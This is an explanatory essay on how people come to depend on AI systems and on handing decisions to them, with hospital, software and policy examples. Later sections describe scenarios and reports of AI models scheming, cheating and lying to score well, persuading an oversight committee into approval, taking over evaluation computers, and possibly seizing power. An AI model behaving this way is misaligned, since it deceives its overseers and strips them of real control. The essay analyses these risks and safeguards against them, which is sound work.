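A doctor who is out of practice needs someone to retrain her. Suppose a hospital has 40 senior doctors. Four retire each year, and four trainees start a ten-year training. Because the AI system is doing so well, the hospital stops taking trainees, then starts again five years later. The shortage doesn't begin for another five years, because earlier trainees are still finishing. Then nobody qualifies for five years, and the number of senior doctors falls to 20.

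People sometimes stop training for a job before AI can do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer enter it, and the resulting shortage makes AI more necessary. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Hospitals kept training radiologists and, ten years later, still need them. If hospitals had taken his advice, they would now have to rely on AI far more, whether or not it was good enough.

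Alternative methods and up-to-date records disappear too. Nurses forget the paper scoring chart they used, and the company that printed it stops doing so. The hospital still has records of how patients fared when doctors decided alone, but they cover patients on older treatments, so after ten years it may have nothing recent to compare the system with.

A check can also fail when the person who should make it is still present. *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven, 2025) considers doctors who use machine learning in life-critical care. A doctor who can't assess the output on the spot can't justify the risk of ignoring it either, so she is morally obliged to follow it. Pozzi and colleagues call her dependence harmful once she is in that position.

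For any one patient, complying may well be the right choice, as it was for the doctor whose system was right in 79 percent of their disagreements. But the same reasoning applies to every doctor on every night. If they all complied, they would still sign the forms, and a hospital that counted signatures would wrongly believe it had a human check. Pozzi and colleagues look for a remedy in how the doctors' working environment is designed. For example, a quick second test would give a doctor a reason to refuse that she could defend at the bedside.

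### Why early choices stick

People who have kept their skills can also get stuck with a technology simply because others have chosen it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two new technologies compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Some buyers prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

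Suppose half of all hospitals prefer prediction system A by 2 points, and the other half prefer system B by 2 points. Each hospital that already uses a system makes it worth 0.2 points more to later buyers. At first each hospital buys the one it prefers, so the lead changes at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin flips. But once A is 11 hospitals ahead, its extra users are worth 2.2 points, and even hospitals that prefer B buy A. After that A's lead can only grow. On average it takes 121 purchases for one system to get that far ahead, and chance determines which one does.

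The winner may not be the better system. B might have become far more accurate with a thousand users, but no hospital can find that out by buying it alone. Delay also increases the subsidy needed to keep hospitals buying B. When A is 11 ahead, the next hospital that prefers B would buy it with a subsidy worth just over 0.2 points, but when A is 100 ahead, the subsidy would have to be worth more than 18 points.

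A prediction system could easily become more useful as more hospitals adopt it. Its vendor has more patients to learn from, new staff arrive already knowing the system, and other companies write software that connects to it. Still, economists dispute how often people get stuck with a worse technology. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, examined the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that the rival layout was faster. So a technology's survival isn't enough to show that a better one was shut out. Switching between general-purpose language models may also be easy, since a hospital can send the same notes in ordinary English to another company's model. But changing suppliers would leave its doctors just as out of practice at working without AI.

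### When people and AI learn from each other

NYUTron, the readmission model, learned from notes that doctors had written. If doctors start reading its warnings before they write their notes, and engineers train the next version on those notes, the new version will learn partly from the old one's output. Doctors may then mistake its agreement with them for independent support.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models such a loop mathematically. A group of people try to estimate a fixed quantity, and each of them makes a new, imprecise measurement in every round. They tell an AI system what they believe. It combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone, and each person combines the report with her own measurements. She mistakenly treats the report as new evidence, although it already includes her earlier belief, so she counts that belief twice.

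The outcome depends on how much weight the people and the system give each other's input. Suppose there are 100 people, the system gives each person's belief a weight of 0.2, and each person gives the system's report a weight of 0.2. Each time confidence passes from the system to the people and back, it is multiplied by 100 × 0.2 × 0.2, which is 4. An early error keeps gaining weight until later measurements hardly count, and the group settles on a wrong value. If both weights are 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25, so old errors fade and the group reaches the truth. The two outcomes divide at a multiplier of 1, which 100 people reach when both weights are 0.1.

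Qiu and colleagues conclude that with enough trust, the group is certain to end up with a false belief, meaning only that it never reaches the exact value. Each person's errors are independent in the model, so the early errors of 100 people would largely cancel out, and the group could settle very close to the truth. The more worrying result is that the group's confidence grows without limit, so it would barely respond if the true value later changed, for instance because a new drug made pneumonia patients less likely to return.

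The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people who repeatedly consulted an authority about a political or social question. The authority learned its opinions from them. In every run, the group ended up close to one extreme. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts, whereas real people see other sources.

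Their evidence from real life is mixed. They examined about 840,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year and measured the variety of ideas in users' messages. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Variety tended to turn downward when a new version replaced an old one, as one would expect if each version learned from users and then influenced them. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant. They say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Less variety also doesn't prove that people are stuck, since a group can lose variety by abandoning a mistake.

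### Why no one can afford to stop first

Competition might still keep a manager who understood all of this from acting on it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI improves, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to companies that don't.

Suppose two software companies each earn 100 before costs and spend 10 on having people review AI-written code, so each keeps 90. If one stops reviewing, it saves the 10 and takes 20 from its rival by releasing faster, but undetected faults cost it 15. It ends up with 105 and its rival with 70. If both stop, neither takes anything from the other, faults cost each of them 15, and each keeps 85. Whatever the other does, each company earns more by stopping, so both stop and end up with less than they had at the start. Neither can resume reviewing alone without falling from 85 to 70.

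Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole societies. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might notice and object, but companies that had grown rich from AI could use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of human influence could become permanent without any AI system trying to seize power.

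Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that every feedback in this account makes things worse. It includes almost no organised resistance, no serious conflict and no change of mind, although people have responded to earlier technologies in all these ways. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major conflict before the AI arrives.

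This is a good objection to treating the decline as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the decline can't happen. Jedlička himself includes lock-in among the processes he expects. In the example of the two companies, resistance would have to restore code reviews at both, because either company would lose by restoring them alone, even if its managers regretted losing them. A rule requiring both companies to review their code would leave both better off. Airlines compete fiercely, but they all pay for regular simulator training for their pilots because regulators require it.

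### When dependence does no harm

Most people in rich countries can't work out a square root by hand, and few of them mind. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilot, which people also learned to trust. Dependence on calculators is harmless because a shopkeeper whose calculator breaks can borrow one made by a different company and get the same answers. If every calculator failed, the methods would still be in books. Autopilot is a less reassuring comparison. Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

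People have also reversed their dependence on some technologies. In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It resumed teaching the subject in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with the satellites. Resuming was fairly easy because the tables and sextants still existed and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject.

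Dependence becomes lock-in when restoring an alternative would take longer than people can safely manage without one. A shopkeeper can wait an hour for a new calculator. A navy can spend a few years retraining its officers before a war, but not during one. A hospital is locked in if its doctors would need a year to recover their judgment, because they would have patients to assess the morning after its discharge system failed. Opacity makes lock-in more likely because people can't learn an opaque system's methods by reading its weights, the way they can relearn square roots from a textbook.

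People must also be able to notice that they need the alternative, which Wiener's factory owner failed to do, and they must be free to use it. A company that would lose its customers by slowing down is locked in even if all its reviewers have kept their skills.

### What it costs to keep a way out

The most direct way to keep a skill is to use it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend having doctors regularly work or do simulations with the AI off, and recording separately how well they do with and without it.

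When doctors practise without AI on real patients, they miss some adenomas that AI would have helped them find. The number depends on how much the AI helps. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, mainly by finding small ones. At those rates, a clinic that did 200 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI would miss adenomas in about 29 more patients than if it always used AI. At the Polish rates of 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without, it would miss them in about six more. The patients examined without AI bear this risk so that later patients will have a capable doctor if the AI fails, and the clinic should tell them so.

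Some practice takes much less time and doesn't withhold the system's help from anyone. For example, a ward doctor can spend a few minutes writing down her own judgment about a discharge before she sees the system's. This also gives the hospital an up-to-date record of how well its doctors judge alone, which the Polish clinics would have lost if they had used AI every day. The method doesn't work for colonoscopy, because the AI marks growths while the doctor is looking.

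A second AI supplier protects a hospital if the first one fails or raises its prices. The hospital has to pay both suppliers and keep its records in a form that both systems can read. It should also use the second system on some wards all the time, so that staff have practice with it before they need it. Having a second supplier protects the hospital much less against errors that both systems share, and not at all against its doctors forgetting how to work without either system.

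A hospital can test its plan for working without the system by switching the system off for a one-day drill. The programmers Weizenbaum described were afraid to touch their programs because they didn't know what depended on them. A drill lets the staff find out what depends on the system while they can still turn it back on.

Suppose a hospital spends £200,000 a year on the practice, the second supplier and the drills, and would lose £5 million if it lost the system without them. These precautions are worth paying for if the chance of losing the system is more than 4 percent a year. But even at 5 percent, a hospital that skipped them would save money in 19 years out of 20 and look better run than its neighbours. Few managers will keep paying unless a regulator or insurer requires every hospital to do the same.

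## Should people hand over decisions they can no longer check?

A hospital that has paid for drills and practice can take its discharge decisions back from the system. Some AI researchers expect that people will give AI systems far bigger decisions, such as how to build the next generation of AI or what to offer a rival country in a treaty. People might be unable to check those decisions or take back the power to make them. Researchers call this a handoff and disagree about when, if ever, it should happen.

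### Trust and decisions

People can trust an AI system, hand decisions over to it, or both. They trust it, in the sense used here, when it could choose to do them serious harm and they count on it not to, whether or not it has promised anything. They hand decisions over to it when its recommendations are always carried out, even if a person still formally approves them.

Trusting an AI is different from letting it make decisions. A programmer who has Claude write most of her code has to trust it a little if it is good enough at hacking to hide a security hole she would miss. She still makes the decisions if she chooses how to organise the program. She hands those over too if she states only a goal and accepts the result unless she can see within two seconds that it is absurd. A hospital that lets an AI system choose the pictures in its corridors hands over decisions but hardly any trust,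 because the system can't do much harm with pictures.

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, contains much larger examples. By September 2027, thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-4 write a company's code, help secure its network and advise its leaders. The company then asks Agent-4 to design its own successor. Agent-4 seems loyal, but if it isn't, the company could lose everything and the AI's successors might control the world. By July 2028, in one version of the story, an AI called Safer-4 obeys a human Oversight Committee but in practice makes nearly all the important decisions.

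Evidence that justifies trusting an AI may not justify handing decisions over to it. A charity's board might find a candidate for director who never lies and would leave quietly if dismissed, but still refuse to appoint her because she takes bigger risks than they would. An AI system could likewise be honest and obedient but have slightly different aims from the people it works for.

Some critics think the phrase "handing over trust" is too vague to test. One person may say that people should never hand over trust and another that they inevitably will, even though both expect the same events. The employees of a large company could ruin it if they all decided to, but few people would say that its shareholders have handed over trust. These critics would rather ask how much oversight people keep, and whether power lies with one AI system or several competing ones.

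There may be no single moment when people hand over their decisions to an AI, but they can still measure how far the handover has gone. A company could count how many of an AI's last 1,000 recommendations its staff changed, and how long they spent on each. If they changed 200 last year and only two this year, the advice may have improved, but if they also spent two seconds on each one, they are no longer making the decisions. Comparing AIs to employees is also imperfect, because thousands of employees would have to plot together in secret, while copies of one model might all act alike without discussing it.

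### What is the committee's agreement worth?

In *AI 2027*, Safer-4 negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and puts it into effect, and the Oversight Committee doesn't object. Whenever committee members objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong, and they always eventually agreed and felt they had only wasted time.

The committee's agreement is evidence that the treaty is good only if its members would be less likely to agree to a bad one. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 proposals are good, and that the AI can persuade the committee to approve all of those and 95 of the 100 bad ones. An approved proposal is then 90.5 percent likely to be good, compared with 90 percent before the committee reviewed it. If the members could reject half of the bad proposals while still approving all the good ones, their approval would raise the figure to 94.7 percent.

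The members may have changed their minds for good reasons, but they can't easily tell whether the AI's argument convinced them because it was right or because they couldn't find the mistake in it. When researchers planted errors in an AI's moral reasoning, most readers failed to report a missing step, and the committee faces a far cleverer AI than the one in that experiment. A president who makes every decision himself, but only from briefings that an AI wrote, has much the same problem.

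The committee could test whether its members can tell sound proposals from damaging ones. Outside experts could secretly insert a damaging clause into some proposals and have the AI defend them as well as it can. If the members approve these as often as the sound ones, their approval is no evidence that a proposal is sound. The members could also write down what they expect to go wrong, and by when, before the AI answers their concerns. Comparing those predictions with what happened a year later would give them better grounds for deferring to the AI than having lost every argument with it.

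Even the committee in the story provides some protection. Like Lem's advisers, it would presumably refuse to put a drug secretly in the drinking water, however well the AI argued for it. Its approval of a treaty is therefore some evidence that the treaty contains nothing the committee's members would find repugnant, but very little evidence that the treaty will work.

### Deferring on purpose

The committee drifted into its position, but Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks developers may have to defer to AI systems deliberately. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) gives his reasons. He expects companies and governments that insist on making decisions themselves to fall behind those that don't. He also expects AI systems to become too capable for people to restrain one that turns against them.

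He uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with outside dangers such as a rival's AI, and decide on strategy. People would still make the long-run decisions, such as how to govern the Earth. The AI systems would remain *corrigible*, meaning they would let people correct them. He thinks that doing this in a rush would be hugely risky and that buying more time would be much better, but he is mainly asking what a developer should do if it has run out of time.

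Greenblatt sets aside a large part of the difficulty. He assumes that the first systems people defer to aren't *scheming* (pretending to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing their own), that nobody has tampered with their training, and that they don't behave differently when they recognise a test. It is reasonable to set these problems aside to study the others, but his estimate depends on these assumptions. He guesses that if deference starts well, the AI systems have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 percent chance that the first systems aren't scheming, and a 60 percent chance that deference then starts well. Using 90 percent for the last step, the chance of success by this route is about 38 percent.

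The first AI systems to be handed these decisions wouldn't have to be perfect. They would try to make their successors wiser, more competent and better aligned with what people want, and each generation would do the same for the next. Greenblatt calls the starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference", since a ball released anywhere inside a basin rolls to the bottom.

In an invented example, a system with *n* serious flaws in its judgment builds a successor with *n*²/10 flaws on average, because a flawed system is worse at finding flaws. If the first system has eight, its successor has about six, and the fourth successor has fewer than 0.3. If the first system has 12, its successor has about 14, and the fourth has about 185. Flaws decrease over the generations only if the first system has fewer than ten, but a developer who can't count flaws may see little difference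 between a system with eight and one with 12.

Greenblatt feels fairly confident that something like this basin exists, though he says nobody knows exactly how it works and worries it may be very hard to get into. He suggests aiming for systems whose judgment matches that of the best human experts and stays sound through the equivalent of decades of work. Those experts disagree strongly about what to do, but he thinks this is tolerable because AI systems could pursue many strategies at once and settle many of the disagreements by experiment. This is less reassuring for questions that no experiment can settle in time.

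A developer can train a model to write programs by running the programs it writes, or to prove theorems by checking its proofs. Training a model to give strategic advice is harder because nobody can quickly test a treaty or an argument that the next AI will be safe. Trainers could reward the answers that experts like, but the model would then learn the experts' mistakes too. In the early 1980s, for example, many heart specialists would have rewarded a model for recommending the drugs for irregular heartbeats that turned out to kill patients. A trial exposed that mistake, but many strategic decisions can't be tested in a trial, or people learn the result only after they have acted.

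Greenblatt therefore needs systems that work well and in good faith on tasks that nobody could have graded during training. Good results on tasks that people can grade are some evidence of this, but a model might do well on those only because someone was grading them.

### Help or high scores?

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores. These models increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. Penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, which is consistent with Google's training accident.

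When people can easily check a model's work, it usually has to do the task well to score well, but when they can't, it may score better by convincing the grader. If Safer-4's trainers had rewarded it for winning the committee's approval, it might well have learned to give patient explanations that ended every argument, whether or not its treaties were good.

Christiano said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at about even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He added that these figures are personal opinion and that no quantitative model supports them. He also described an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thought it unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

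Those are big exceptions, so the incident is better evidence that models will break rules to get a high score than that they will try to seize power. But that is already a serious problem when people hand over decisions, because an adviser that favors approval over results could give bad advice for years without ever trying to take over.

Christiano nevertheless expects people to rely on AI more. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports his prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will need AI systems to review other AI systems. Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, reports his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and that the hope is for AI systems to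 find the solution themselves. People would then be relying on AI for the work on which they are least able to tell a good answer from one that is merely convincing.

### Early, late or never

Greenblatt favours handing over early, to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. He thinks weaker systems are less likely to scheme and that people can judge more of their work. Waiting for a more capable system would also save little time. Suppose people need 90 days to prepare the handoff, and the system must then do work that would take people 200 days. A system working at 20 times human speed would finish in 10 days, and one working at 500 times human speed would finish in less than half a day. The total would fall only from 100 days to just over 90. He also worries that companies will put off preparing for a handoff because it sounds frightening, while still building more powerful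 systems.

This argument against waiting for a cleverer system is good if the developer can't slow down, but much weaker if it can, because the developer could use the extra months to prepare the handoff. Handing over too early also gives up the chance that something else might have helped in those months, such as a rival's project failing or governments reaching an agreement.

Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger and former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues for a later and much fuller handoff in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). The blogger quotes the end of "The Evitable Conflict" and sides with Calvin, who thought it might be wonderful for the Machines to rule. In the blogger's view, AI systems could become wiser and more virtuous than people and decide fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. They should also, the blogger argues,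 be willing to revise their values when they find better arguments, because today's moral beliefs may contain terrible mistakes.

On this view, people should hand over most high-stakes decisions to AI systems only after getting strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, have stable preferences, and are good at moral philosophy. The systems should also have succeeded at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then spent a period advising people on the biggest decisions.

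These conditions are sensible, but the most important ones are the hardest to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. If it were, the philosophers might be in the same position as the Oversight Committee. A company's accounts would show whether the AI could run a business, but not whether it was right about how many people there should be, one of the questions Bentham's Bulldog thinks the future depends on. And if the AI recommended something that people found repugnant, they would struggle to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or gone wrong.

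Bentham's Bulldog compares a handoff to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to politicians, though voters can remove politicians. One proposed route to a handoff would give political rights to digital minds, which could become numerous enough to make nearly all the decisions. If eight billion people voted alongside 72 billion digital minds, people would have a tenth of the votes and couldn't remove anyone by themselves. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this because so much may depend on the quality of the decisions, and suggests, as a compromise, that people keep control of the resources nearest to them.

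Some forecasters expect companies to trust AI systems too early and hand over decisions to them too late. The systems might run their own data centres and improve themselves, which would enable them to seize power, while officials slowly approved orders that the systems could have handled better alone. People would then run most of the risk and miss much of the benefit. Still, this arrangement could make sense if people had good reason to think that the systems would obey them but not that the systems shared their aims, as with the charity's honest but reckless director.

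A handoff might also be temporary. AI systems that took charge in a crisis might slow AI development, since they could be better than people at negotiating and keeping agreements. They might then return the decisions once the danger had passed. People who expect this think governments should keep their own decision-making institutions going in the meantime. But officials who spend ten years reviewing an AI's treaties get practice at judging treaties but not at writing them, so a foreign ministry could keep all its staff and still have nobody who can negotiate a treaty.

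AI systems could also return decisions without giving up the power to do harm. Suppose they let parliament decide everything again but continued to run the banks and the army's networks. Parliament would govern only for as long as the AI systems allowed it. A handoff is reversible only if people can end it even when the AI systems object. A hospital can do that with its discharge system, but Agent-4's makers might not be able to, because Agent-4 helped design their security.

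The surest way to avoid handing decisions over to AI is not to build systems capable of taking them over. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the group thinks development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

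Never handing over would also be risky, because people may not always handle increasingly powerful weapons responsibly. If human control carried a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance over 200 years would be about 63 percent. That would be a reason to hand over eventually, but not to hurry. Waiting five years would add only about 2.5 percentage points of risk, which would be worth it if the extra time cut the chance of a disastrous handoff from 30 to 20 percent. An AI arms race during those five years would change the calculation, so much of the disagreement about timing depends on whether governments could stop one.

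### Anthropic's fourteen-day wait

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development but not stop it altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. One of his measures for slowing down concerns the point at which AI systems start to build their successors.

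Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, this short delay is meant to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. During the wait, staff can still use the new model for alignment, security and safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

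The wait would slow progress only a little. Lifland estimates that using it throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is short because research would continue with the previous AI, which is only slightly behind. Lifland also sees the wait as useful practice at slowing down. But it gives staff no practice at working without AI, because they can use the older one.

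Amodei proposes the wait mainly as a speed limit, but Anthropic could also use the time to study the model. In two weeks, staff could give it tens of thousands of tasks, enough to reveal even fairly rare kinds of cheating. They could also watch how it behaved in safety research, which is similar enough to capabilities research to give some evidence of how it would behave there too.

A two-week wait wouldn't reveal mistakes that take months to cause harm, such as bad strategic advice or a subtle flaw in a successor's design. It wouldn't reliably expose a scheming model either, because the model could behave well until the wait was over. Staff would also learn little about tasks on which they can't recognise cheating, and those tasks matter most for a handoff.

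Critics doubt that anyone could tell whether Anthropic had kept to the rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider is watching and that the company itself draws the line between capabilities work and safety work. A project to make a model better at finding mistakes in its own code, for example, could count as either. The lack of outside checks is easier to fix. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. If Anthropic let them see what staff used the new model for, they could report any use that broke the rule and any project they thought was mislabeled. Anthropic could also tell them before each wait begins which findings would extend it.
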